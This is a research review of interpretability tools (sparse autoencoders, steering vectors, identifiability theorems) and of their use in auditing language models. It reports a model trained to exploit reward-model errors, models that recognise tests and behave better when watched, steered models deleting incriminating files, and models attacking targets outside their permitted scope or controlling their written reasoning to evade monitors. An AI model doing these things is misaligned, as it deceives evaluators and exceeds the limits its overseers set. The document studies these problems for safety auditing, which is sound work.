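
The researchers then used final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Some of their datasets were lists of 100 to 200 word pairs, such as "king" and "queen", or an English word and its French translation. Others were existing benchmarks on truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and professional biographies. They matched each labelled concept with a latent and averaged the absolute correlations. The results for Gemma include these:

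| Dataset | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated language changes | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| Gender and language, separately or together | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
| Biographies | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.973 |

The SSAE's large win is on word pairs that mix English–French and English–German changes. On the benchmarks closest to safety work, its margin over ordinary SAEs was small, and the probe, which had the labels, did much better on sycophancy and refusal. The SSAE's advantage on biographies was well within the variation between runs. On Pythia, it scored 0.709 on the correlated language pairs, against 0.697 for a ready-made SAE, and did worse than all four ordinary SAEs on sycophancy.

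Its English-to-French direction, learned from words for occupations, did transfer to words for household objects, where it predicted the French activations well. Ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

In an important departure from the theorem, the SSAE in the language model experiments had as many latents as the activation had entries, because nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text. In a separate check, the researchers compared an oversized SSAE like this with one of the correct size. With the oversized SSAE, the correlation score fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the word pairs, but steering became more accurate, meaning that steering vectors pointed more closely along the true difference. The researchers had predicted that higher identifiability scores would go with better steering. They accept that this result counts against a simple link between the two,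 but say it is unclear whether the latents had become more mixed.

They also steered Gemma's writing towards female pronouns, using the decoder column that best matched gender labels. The SSAE's vector did this at a lower strength than one from an ordinary SAE. But counting pronouns doesn't test the theorem's main guarantee, that nothing else changes. In the published samples for the prompt "The CEO of the tech startup announced", none of the three unsteered continuations was about the CEO leaving, while nine of the twelve steered ones were about a resignation, retirement or departure. The vector may not be the cause, because "announced her" leads naturally to "resignation", and the model may have its own stereotypes about female executives. Still, steering for gender also changed the story in these samples.

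Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues say that the method needs no special data because researchers can pair any two texts at random. Their language model experiments did not test this, since they used deliberately contrasting pairs. The theorem would probably be harder to apply to random pairs, because two unrelated texts can differ in almost anything. $V$ might then contain more concepts than the activation has entries, in which case its columns could not be linearly independent. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary and do not claim that SSAEs are better than SAEs in general.

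### Sorted data instead of pairs

An earlier result relies on sorted collections of data. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, define a concept as a linear function of a hidden representation $z$, so that an input has the concept to degree $b$ if $\langle a, z\rangle = b$. The researcher needs one general collection, such as photographs of all sorts of objects, and further collections filtered for particular concepts, such as dark red objects. The filter can be noisy. If $p(z)$ is the density of the general collection, the filtered one has density

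$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\,q\big(b - \langle a, z\rangle\big),$$

where $q$ describes the noise.

Dividing one density by the other leaves only $q(b - \langle a, z\rangle)$, up to a constant factor. The observed data $x$ may be a complicated nonlinear function of $z$, but that function changes both densities by the same factor, so the factor cancels too. A researcher can therefore estimate the ratio from the raw data, and it depends on an input only through the input's concept value, $\langle a, z\rangle$.

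Rajendran and colleagues prove that $n$ one-dimensional concepts need only $n + 2$ datasets, under assumptions they call mild. Most earlier guarantees needed about as many datasets as the representation has dimensions. The new result needs fewer because it recovers only the chosen concepts, up to order, scale and a shift, rather than the full representation. Twelve datasets could cover ten concepts in a representation with thousands of dimensions. But somebody has to choose the ten concepts and sort the data by concept, so the method can't reveal a concept that nobody thought of. The SSAE needs no concept labels during training.

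They also used their theory to explain why adding a vector can make a language model more truthful, and proposed adding a matrix instead. In preliminary tests, this improved the TruthfulQA results of LLaMA, Meta's family of models. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues mention a later method, published by Goyal and colleagues in 2025, that uses contrasting data to identify concepts behind a chosen behaviour. It does not produce steering vectors.

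### Matching a claim to its evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues want researchers to state three things for every claim about a model's internals: the target quantity (the *estimand*), the interventions that would measure it, and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves open. In the gender experiment, the estimand could be the change in the share of female pronouns, and the intervention is adding multiples of one vector at the last layer. The equivalence class contains every vector with the same effect on pronouns, whatever else it does to the text.

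To choose the right target, they use a ladder of three kinds of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
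| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak worked, which change to the activations would have produced a refusal? | The change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

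Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. For example, a probe that predicts refusal perfectly might be detecting an earlier concept, such as how alarming the prompt sounds, that influences both the activations and the refusal.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for neural networks, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently. The hard part is deciding what to hold fixed, because later layers may compensate for the change, and the result depends on whether the researcher allows this.

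An intervention can also succeed for several incompatible reasons. Take a network with two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. It has four hidden neurons, which respond to "either input", "both inputs", "only the first" and "only the second". The output neuron adds up the hidden neurons, with a negative sign for "both inputs", and is active if the total exceeds 0.5. We can switch off any subset of the hidden neurons and check whether the output is still correct on all four inputs. Of the 16 possible subsets to keep, six pass. The two smallest have no neuron in common:

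- "either input" minus "both inputs";
- "only the first" plus "only the second".

Each pair is a complete explanation of the behaviour, so a researcher who found one might call it the mechanism. Removing that pair would reveal the mistake, because the other pair would still give the right output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a component is necessary as well as sufficient.

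Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in small networks trained to compute logical functions. When they enumerated the candidate explanations, several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several logical interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm and searching for it in the activations did not give a unique answer either. Large models probably have more possible explanations, and nobody can enumerate them.

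### How often claims outrun the evidence

The position paper includes a pilot study of how common such mismatches are, covering 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with human oversight. It gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording, and recorded a gap if the wording's level was higher. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% had a gap, and 12.4% had a gap of two levels. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

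Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Agreement was 0.66 on the level of the method, but only 0.56 on the level of the wording. Agreement on confidence was 0.11, so the main annotator's lower confidence about claims with larger gaps may not be a reliable sign of difficulty. When Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, its gap rate fell to 41.9%.

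The headline figure also depends on how one interprets a few common verbs. The study's instructions place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, so a probing paper that says a model "encodes" a concept has a gap of two levels. But the authors' checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, which would remove the gap. The authors also ignored hedges when scoring claims. Recoding some conventional phrases lowered the rate to 47.0%.

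The study gives reasonable evidence that interpretability papers often use causal language loosely. It does not show that the papers' findings are wrong, and the team warns against reading it that way. One of its examples of overstated language comes from a paper whose results several groups have replicated. A more relevant test for the position paper would be whether claims with a gap fail to replicate or generalise more often than claims without one. The team collected information on replication but reported results only on wording.

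### Does success on a proxy presuppose identification?

The position paper's strongest argument, made in reply to the pragmatists, is that success on a proxy is little evidence of success on the real goal until researchers have ruled out rival explanations.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't require a unique dictionary. If several explanations fit all the evidence, a prediction about a new situation is safe if they all imply it, even if they describe the model's features differently. The paper defines a quantity as identifiable if it is constant across the equivalence class. That quantity can be a detector's accuracy in deployment, so a pragmatist doesn't have to identify the features to determine it.

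Varied tests can often rule out rival explanations without a theorem. In the example with sentiment and topic, the SSAE's sentiment direction was $a - cb$, with $c$ unknown. A researcher could steer with it, measure how much the topic changes, and calculate $c$. One measurement is enough to rule out infinitely many rivals only because, under the linear model, they differ in a single number. Without some account of how the rivals can differ, a researcher can't know when they have run enough tests.

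The SSAE's data condition can supply that account. It requires that, for any two concepts, some text pairs change the first without the second, which is a useful plan for testing any method. For 1,000 concepts, 13 kinds of text pair could be enough. There are 1,716 ways to choose six kinds out of 13, so each concept can have its own set of six in which it changes. No set of six contains another, so for any two concepts, some kind of pair changes the first and not the second. However, the designer has to know the concepts. Random pairs will also vary unknown concepts, but then nobody can check that they vary separately.

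Joshi, Mueller and colleagues claim too much in their position paper when they use identifiability to explain past failures. They say that SAE probes failed on changed data in Kantamneni and colleagues' study because the training data did not identify which features should generalise, and that the theory makes this predictable. But the ordinary probes in that study had no guarantee either, and they did better, so the lack of a guarantee can't explain why the SAE probes did worse.

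DeepMind makes the same demand informally when it advises researchers to keep asking how a method could do well on the proxy and still fail at the goal. The remaining disagreement is about whether to write the rivals down formally. That seems worth doing when the rivals have a simple structure, as they do for linear steering vectors. It helps less with deception by future models, because without examples researchers can't run the varied tests or check a theorem's assumptions. They could at least use the theorem to decide which pairs of examples to collect.

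## Two audits that used model internals without a guarantee

Researchers have no examples of deception by future models, but they can use partial substitutes. They can deliberately train a bad objective into a model and see whether auditors find it, or study a real model that behaves suspiciously well in tests. Anthropic has led an audit of each kind, and neither relied on an identifiability theorem.

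### A planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the first audit. The planted objective was based on a known weakness in how companies train assistants. A *reward model*, a second network that predicts human preferences, scores the assistant's answers, and training pushes the assistant towards high scores. Reward models make mistakes, which an assistant can learn to exploit instead of giving better answers.

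To produce this behaviour, the researchers first trained a language model on synthetic documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. Afterwards the model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just specific habits.

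Four teams then looked for anything concerning in the model and tried to explain it, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

SAE latents helped by linking the model's behaviour to its training data. A researcher can look up the training passages on which a latent is most active, and for some latents these included the synthetic documents about reward models, which offered a good explanation for the odd behaviour. But semantic search, which turns each document into a vector and returns the ones closest in meaning to a query, also found the relevant documents without an SAE, so it is unclear how much the SAE added.

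The study's claim is that auditors with enough access to a model can find its hidden objective. The evidence is unusually good because the researchers knew the objective and could check each team's answer against it. Google DeepMind cites the study as a proxy task that tests understanding directly, and lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks SAEs have done well.

The result is more informative about access than about SAEs. The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered, though the success of semantic search suggests it was the data. The objective was also easier to trace than a naturally occurring one might be, because the training data contained documents that described it. If a model learned to exploit its reward model purely by trial and error, there would be no such documents to find. Finally, the game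 used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it didn't show how often the teams would have reported one in a model that had none.

A latent only had to lead the teams to documents they could read for themselves, so they didn't need a unique dictionary. A different SAE with different latents would have worked just as well if it led to the same documents.

### A model that recognised its tests

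The second audit had no planted answer. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in September 2025, describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. One test used 100 *honeypots*, invented scenarios that give a model working on its own a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

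A perfect score means little if the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception, could not rule out that recognising the tests had partly caused the low rates of deception it measured (Fortune, 2025). One solution is to discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. Anthropic objected that this works only if the model mentions every test it recognises, and set out to check whether unspoken recognition also affected behaviour.

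The researchers began without a fixed hypothesis about what had changed inside the model. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of a version saved partway through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Its latents are numbered past one million, so it must have had at least that many. They checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other versions of the model, then ranked the latents by how much their average activation grew between an early version and the final one.

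Several of the fastest-growing latents on the misalignment tests concerned fake or fictional material. A latent labelled "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two tests, including the honeypots. On the honeypots, the researchers measured the latents only on the prompts, so this latent could not simply have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. Most labels were machine-written, but the researchers wrote the ones for the important latents.

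This was not the only clue. Written remarks about being tested had also become more common during training, and the researchers give both findings as reasons for focusing on the problem. They also confirmed the trend without an SAE, by exaggerating the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model. If $\ell$ and $\ell'$ are the scores the two models give to each possible next token, the exaggerated model uses

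$$\ell + \alpha(\ell - \ell').$$

Raising $\alpha$ above zero made remarks about testing more frequent, and they often came earlier in the response.

### Subtracting the recognition

To test whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from each of 14 directions that might represent recognition, one at a time. Ten of the directions were SAE atoms. Four of these belonged to the latents that had grown during training, and the researchers found the other six less systematically, for instance by looking at which latents were active when the model mentioned a test.

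The remaining four directions came from *contrastive pairs* of prompts, and needed no SAE. For one pair the two prompts were "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." If $a(x)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $x$, the direction is

$$v = a(x^+) - a(x^-),$$

where $x^+$ is the fictional prompt and $x^-$ the real one. Whatever the two prompts share cancels, as it does in the sparse shift autoencoder. The researchers then replaced every activation $a$ in a test with $a - \beta v$, at every token, where $\beta$ sets the strength. A second pair contrasted a hypothetical situation with a current one, and a third described the assistant as either being tested in a simulated conversation or having an ordinary one. The fourth contrasted a statement that the assistant was being tested with no statement at all, so its direction probably includes effects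 of adding any sentence.

All 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned a test. The effect on misaligned actions varied:

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Mostly 0% or 1–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
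| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The commonly quoted 8% is therefore the highest result from 14 directions on one of three tests. Google DeepMind describes it as the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 "did in fact" show misalignment. That is too strong, because there is no reason to think the most damaging direction gives the most accurate estimate. The sample is also small, and by a standard calculation, eight misaligned actions in 100 prompts are compatible with an underlying rate from about 4% to 15%.

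Anthropic claimed only that recognising tests accounts for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Even when steered with the worst direction, Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on the honeypots than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4's rate on research sabotage was over 40%. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering and in some cases did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, so some of the later improvement was probably real.

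### Latents against contrastive pairs

The SAE atoms and the contrastive directions were about equally useful for steering. In a further experiment, an auditing model held long conversations with Sonnet 4.5 in 50 scenarios, and another score measured how concerning Sonnet's behaviour was. Anthropic names the atom for "fake or suspicious content" and the contrast between fictional and real scenarios as two directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Google DeepMind counts this audit among its evidence against SAEs and says a single contrastive pair gave the best result.

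This ranking is not very reliable, because the researchers did not apply the two methods at equal strength. They scaled every SAE atom to the same length, a fixed multiple of the average activation's length, but multiplied the contrastive directions by a common number, which left some longer than others. A direction might have worked better only because it was longer. Still, a tie is a poor result for the SAE, because an SAE with a million latents takes a large training run and a contrastive pair takes two sentences to make.

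The SAE contributed in the earlier step. Researchers can rank a million latents by how much they have grown without knowing what to look for, whereas they need a concept in mind to write a contrastive pair. This fits the distinction Peng, Movva and colleagues draw between known and unknown concepts, but it is a weak example because the model's own written remarks pointed in the same direction.

### Did the steering do something else?

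Steering can damage a model, and a damaged model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind considers this the main difficulty in such work, and Anthropic ran several checks for it.

The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand to get large effects without making the model incoherent, and used a classifier to exclude garbled transcripts. These steps catch only obvious damage. In one honeypot, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about it, which is unusual when models misbehave unprompted. The researchers suggest that steering may have put the model into a mode of taking every available action, or made it reason less well.

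A better check was to steer away from ten randomly chosen SAE atoms of the same length. This reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. If each random atom was tested on all 100 honeypots, that is zero in about 1,000 runs, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the 8–9%. The check is weaker for the contrastive directions, because the random atoms matched only the SAE atoms in length.

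Random atoms can't rule out a more specific problem, which the researchers raise themselves. Suppose that $e$ is the direction for recognising a test, $g$ is a separate direction for behaving ethically, and the chosen direction is

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}(e + g).$$

If $v$ combines test recognition with ethical content, subtracting it weakens both. The model would then mention tests less often and misbehave more often, even if recognising a test had no influence on its ethics. The researchers think this unlikely because the contrastive prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the top examples for the SAE latents don't suggest ethical content. This argument depends on how the prompts and examples read, so it has the weaknesses of legibility as evidence. Steering in scenarios that contain no sign of a test would help settle this. If misbehaviour rose by as much there, $v$ would have to contain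 something besides recognition.

The researchers also looked for the effect in behaviour they hadn't altered. They ran the early version of the model ten times on each honeypot and tested whether the four latents that had grown could predict its behaviour. Among the runs where the model didn't mention a test, the latents predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly. The researchers conclude that the latents explain a small part of the variation between runs.

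So a change in behaviour, measured against random directions, confirms the second audit. This change supports the claim that these directions affect the model's remarks about tests and, in some scenarios, its conduct. The claim that they do so *by* suppressing recognition depends partly on the labels.

Neither claim needs the SAE's dictionary to be unique. If another training run had split "fake or suspicious content" into two latents, the researchers could have steered with either and measured the effect. Another finding does depend on the dictionary. The researchers report that no latents related to deception or secrecy stood out when they compared versions of the model, and mention this alongside their view that the model was not trying to fool its evaluators. But such latents could not have stood out if the dictionary didn't include them. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments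 are "far from airtight" and that the absence of evidence does not rule out deception.

### Internals in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in his system card review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and effects elsewhere were limited. Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggested. Or asking "is this a test?" might be part of how the model spots misuse. It would then do the same in real use, and the tests would be accurate. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which is true, but the steering experiment alone can't do so, because both interpretations predict that the model will misbehave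 more when its recognition of tests is weaker.

By then the researchers also had activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. Anthropic presents these and SAE latents as practical tools for investigating the model.

Later that spring, Anthropic used SAE latents to search Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. According to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the system card, an automated pipeline picked latents for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. It regularly sampled transcripts during post-training, flagged those in which a chosen latent reached its 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered for concerning behaviour. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, adds that the SAE came from a layer about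 two-thirds of the way through the model and that its latents included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

A threshold at the 99th percentile will always flag something, so a flag is only a reason to read the transcript. The transcript shows whether the model did anything wrong, and it makes no difference whether another SAE would have had the same latent. The pipeline can't show how many bad transcripts it failed to flag. If a kind of misconduct activated none of the chosen latents, the researchers would have to find it another way.

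Some later claims are harder to check by reading transcripts. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. A transcript can show that an action was reckless, but awareness is a claim about what the model represents internally. A latent that is active when a model breaks a rule could mean that the model treats its own action as wrong, or only that the text describes something people usually disapprove of. To tell which, researchers would at least need to show that weakening the latent changes what the model does. This finding depends on internals more than any other in the recent cards. It requires the features to have the meaning that the researchers give them, but it doesn't require the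 list of features to be complete.

The main conclusions in the most recent system cards are based on behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model the company's strongest yet on the automated behavioural audit, which tests it in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model keeps the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". Anthropic had raised this assessment from "very low" three weeks earlier, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because of recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

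OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents a problem much like the one with Sonnet 4.5. Its alignment section relies on the model's behaviour and on its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. On a honeypot test built around very difficult hacking problems, Astra never attacked the planted target, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort. But Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol's did. In a simulation of ordinary coding work at OpenAI, it did so in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research measured a rate of 50.6% for Astra on its own tests at maximum effort, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

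To account for models recognising the coding simulation as a test, OpenAI set aside the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation. On the rest, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Anthropic had rejected this method as incomplete a year earlier, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The objection is stronger for Astra, whose written reasoning is a less dependable record. When told to control its reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This shows only what Astra can do when asked, and OpenAI has found no sign that it hides complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

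The UK's AI Security Institute faced a related difficulty. In its simulated hacking tasks, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and it often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. The institute does not yet know whether this made the attacks more likely. One way to test that is to steer Astra away from recognizing a simulation, provided the steering direction doesn't also represent something else.

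OpenAI is exploring activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. It has also set a limit on how much further monitorability may fall before it needs other ways to show that a model's good behaviour will carry over to new situations. A linear probe could monitor activations without a dictionary, but for now most of its labelled examples of sabotage would come from models that researchers have told to misbehave.

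## What a guarantee would add to a safety audit

In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the steering results would have held with a different dictionary, but the remark that no deception latents stood out might not have. The value of a guarantee therefore depends on what an auditor wants to claim. Features can support at least five kinds of claim, which the table lists alongside the three tasks for which Joshi and colleagues propose a minimum form of identifiability.

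| Claim in the audit | Closest task in Joshi and colleagues' list | How unique the dictionary must be |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful feature is present | None | Not at all, if experiments confirm the feature |
| No harmful feature is present | None | Uniqueness is not enough, because the dictionary must be complete |
| Changing this feature changes behaviour | Steering, knowledge editing | Steering: up to mixing within a group of related concepts (blockwise). Editing: up to order and scale (elementwise) |
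| This monitor will keep working | Binary classification | Up to an invertible linear map and a shift (affine) |
| This model differs from the last | None | Up to order and scale if each model has its own dictionary, and not at all if they share one |

Editing needs a stronger guarantee than steering, as a small example shows. Suppose that $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the directions for a model's knowledge of two pathogens, and that an activation contains $3d_1 + d_2$. A second dictionary has the rotated atoms $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(d_2 - d_1)/\sqrt{2}$, with coefficients 2.83 and $-1.41$. Switching off both latents removes $3d_1 + d_2$ in either dictionary, so blockwise identifiability is enough to suppress the whole group. But an auditor who wants to remove only the first pathogen, and switches off the first rotated latent, subtracts $2d_1 + 2d_2$ and leaves $d_1 - d_2$. A third of the first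 pathogen's component remains, and the second's, which the auditor meant to keep, has changed sign.

### Claims that an experiment can settle

One good example is enough to show that a harmful feature is present. *White-Box Interpretability* describes a possible example from Claude Mythos Preview. Latents labelled "rootkit/backdoor", "software vulnerabilities" and "malware/trojan trigger mechanisms" were active as the model found and exploited a trick that it called "sneaky". If a second SAE had no such latents, that would not count against the finding, because it might have divided up the same activations differently.

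What would count is an experiment. Barez and colleagues recommend three tests for a feature. In this case, an auditor could:

- switch the latents off and see whether the model stops using the trick (necessity);
- amplify them in ordinary coding tasks and see whether similar tricks appear (sufficiency);
- check whether anything unrelated changes (specificity).

If the feature fails the necessity test, the model may be able to express the concept through other features. If it fails the specificity test, the feature probably contains other concepts too. None of these tests compares one dictionary with another. A uniqueness theorem can't replace the tests, since an SAE can reliably find features of the text that the network never uses.

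The same tests apply to the claim that changing a feature changes behaviour. The evidence is about one direction, and another auditor can repeat the experiment with the same vector. The stronger claim that the direction is the model's own concept of being tested needs more evidence. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking that the direction has the same effect on different data and that its influence stays within a limited group of dimensions.

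The affine class guarantees that a second auditor could rebuild a monitor from another training run by adjusting its weights, but not that the monitor will work on future inputs. One reason it might fail is that a concept may take up several dimensions. Joshi and colleagues point out that probes trained on different datasets can then find different directions, each capturing only part of the concept. For example, if a model represented two forms of deception in perpendicular directions and the training examples contained only one, the probe could give the other a score of zero.

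Rewording the input can also defeat a monitor. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active SAE features before and after, in five families of open models. After a single replacement, roughly 9 to 15 of the 20 remained in the worst-affected layer. After a language model rephrased the whole sentence, roughly 2 to 10 remained. In the paper's main illustration, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture", but a paraphrase activates features for workplace culture, so an auditor who relies on the features lets the request through.

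Some of this change may be accurate, because the model may process the reworded sentence differently. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases with one synonym. Either way, uniqueness would not help, because two SAEs that matched perfectly would lose the same features.

Uniqueness matters most when an auditor compares a new model with its predecessor by training a separate SAE on each. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same model and found that they shared only 42% of their latents. An auditor using that method would conclude that 58% of the features had changed even if the two models were identical. One way to avoid this is to apply the same SAE to both models, as Anthropic's researchers did with successive versions of Sonnet 4.5, although an SAE trained on one version can lack features that exist only in another. A crosscoder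 also avoids having to match latents between SAEs, because it learns one set of latents for several layers or models at once. The simplest precaution is to train two SAEs on the old model and use their disagreement as the baseline.

A consistency theorem could in principle do better. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs must match if they meet certain conditions and their training activations have the same distribution. So if the SAEs for an old and a new model both met the conditions and did not match, the distribution of activations must have changed. That alone is not very informative, because the activations of two models with different weights will nearly always differ somewhere. An auditor wants to know which atoms changed, but the theorem covers only a complete match.

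### Following a claim of absence

Suppose an auditor trains an SAE on a model, reads every feature label, finds none about sabotage, and reports that the model has no feature for sabotaging its developers' research. An identifiability theorem helps with few of the several steps behind this conclusion.

A guarantee applies only if the theorem's assumptions are true of the model. Chen and colleagues' recovery theorem would give a complete dictionary, but it does not apply to a model with rare features, which are the ones the auditor is worried about. Nelson and colleagues' theorem has weaker assumptions but also a weaker conclusion. If one run has no latent for sabotage, a matching run won't have one either. Agreement between runs can even be a disadvantage in an audit, because inconsistent runs find different rare latents. An auditor who trains nine inconsistent SAEs will therefore see more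 concepts than any one of them contains.

The reconstruction error must also be negligible. Nelson and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M left about a sixth of the average activation's squared length unexplained, and DeepMind's harmful-intent test showed that this kind of error can contain safety-relevant information. The dictionary also describes only one layer, and the feature might be easier to find at another.

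Then there is the question of whether the training data contain the feature often enough. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. A feature active once in 100 million tokens would appear about

$$\frac{512{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} = 5.12$$

times. If the occurrences were independent, the chance of seeing none at all would be $e^{-5.12}$, or 0.6%. For a feature ten times rarer, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance of seeing none is 60%. Real occurrences tend to cluster, so the five might all come from one document. These are not exotic frequencies for a widely used model. If it processed a trillion tokens a day, a feature active once in 100 million tokens would be active 10,000 times a day.

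Five occurrences provide almost no training signal for the SAE to learn the feature. Even if it reconstructed nothing on those five tokens, the average squared error would rise by at most about 0.00000001 for activations of length one, compared with a total of around 0.16. Nelson and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by requiring a small error on essentially every activation. Training to lower the average error does not ensure this.

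Standard practice makes the problem worse, because a latent that had correctly learned a feature this rare would count as dead under Korznikov and colleagues' rule, and Chen and colleagues' algorithm would push it to respond to something else.

Even if the SAE learns the feature, its label also has to be right, and whoever writes the label works from at most five passages. If all five come from a thriller about a research laboratory, "scientific fiction" is a reasonable label, but an auditor searching the labels for sabotage will miss the feature.

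The auditor also needs any sabotage to depend on a dedicated feature. A model might instead sabotage an experiment by combining ordinary features, such as those for editing a file and choosing a parameter, without any single direction representing the whole plan. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility for harmful intent. In that case, readers would be wrong to feel reassured by the statement about the dictionary, even though it was true.

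Finally, deployment has to resemble the setting of the audit. New combinations of concepts can fall outside what the researchers measured, and the model itself may have changed. *White-Box Interpretability* lists among its limitations that the SAE analyses used various early versions of Mythos Preview, whose behaviour may not be representative of the final model, and that the SAEs may be too small to capture all the relevant features. Given these two limitations, an auditor could not make a claim of absence.

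Suppose each of the six steps (the assumptions, the reconstruction, the data, the label, the role of the feature and the deployment) independently has a 90% chance of being sound. The whole argument is then sound with probability $0.9^6$, or 53%. A theorem that removed all doubt about one step would raise this to 59%. The numbers are invented, and the steps are not really independent, but the calculation shows why more research on uniqueness alone can't do much for a claim of absence.

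Auditors can make a more modest claim by measuring how rare a feature can be before their method misses it. They could take a concept the model certainly has, remove most of the text that mentions it from the SAE's training data, and find the lowest frequency at which the SAE still learns a usable latent for it. Chemists report a test's detection limit in a similar way. The auditors could then write that their search found no sabotage feature and would probably have found one that occurred more than, say, once in a million tokens. That claim assumes that sabotage is about as easy to learn and label as the concepts in the trial. The hidden-objective audit used the same idea on a larger scale, since the researchers knew what the teams were supposed to find.

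### What the guarantee does buy

A guarantee comes with a list of conditions, and each condition points to a failure that an auditor can look for before deployment. Joshi and colleagues add that the argument for a claim does not then depend on the size of the model or the amount of data. The first four conditions in this table come from Nelson and colleagues' theorem and the last from the sparse shift autoencoder:

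| Condition | Can an auditor check it? | Failure to expect if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Small reconstruction error on every activation | On a sample | The dictionary leaves out part of what the model represents |
| Atoms that are active together are distinct | For groups that occur in a sample | Two runs have different active latents for the same activation |
| No two atoms always occur together | Yes, for the latents of a trained SAE | One run may replace the two atoms with blends of them |
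| Activations with the same active latents vary enough | Hardly, because most groups occur once at most | Two runs divide the same activations differently |
| Some pairs of texts change one concept and not the other | For concepts that the auditor can label | Steering one concept moves the other too |

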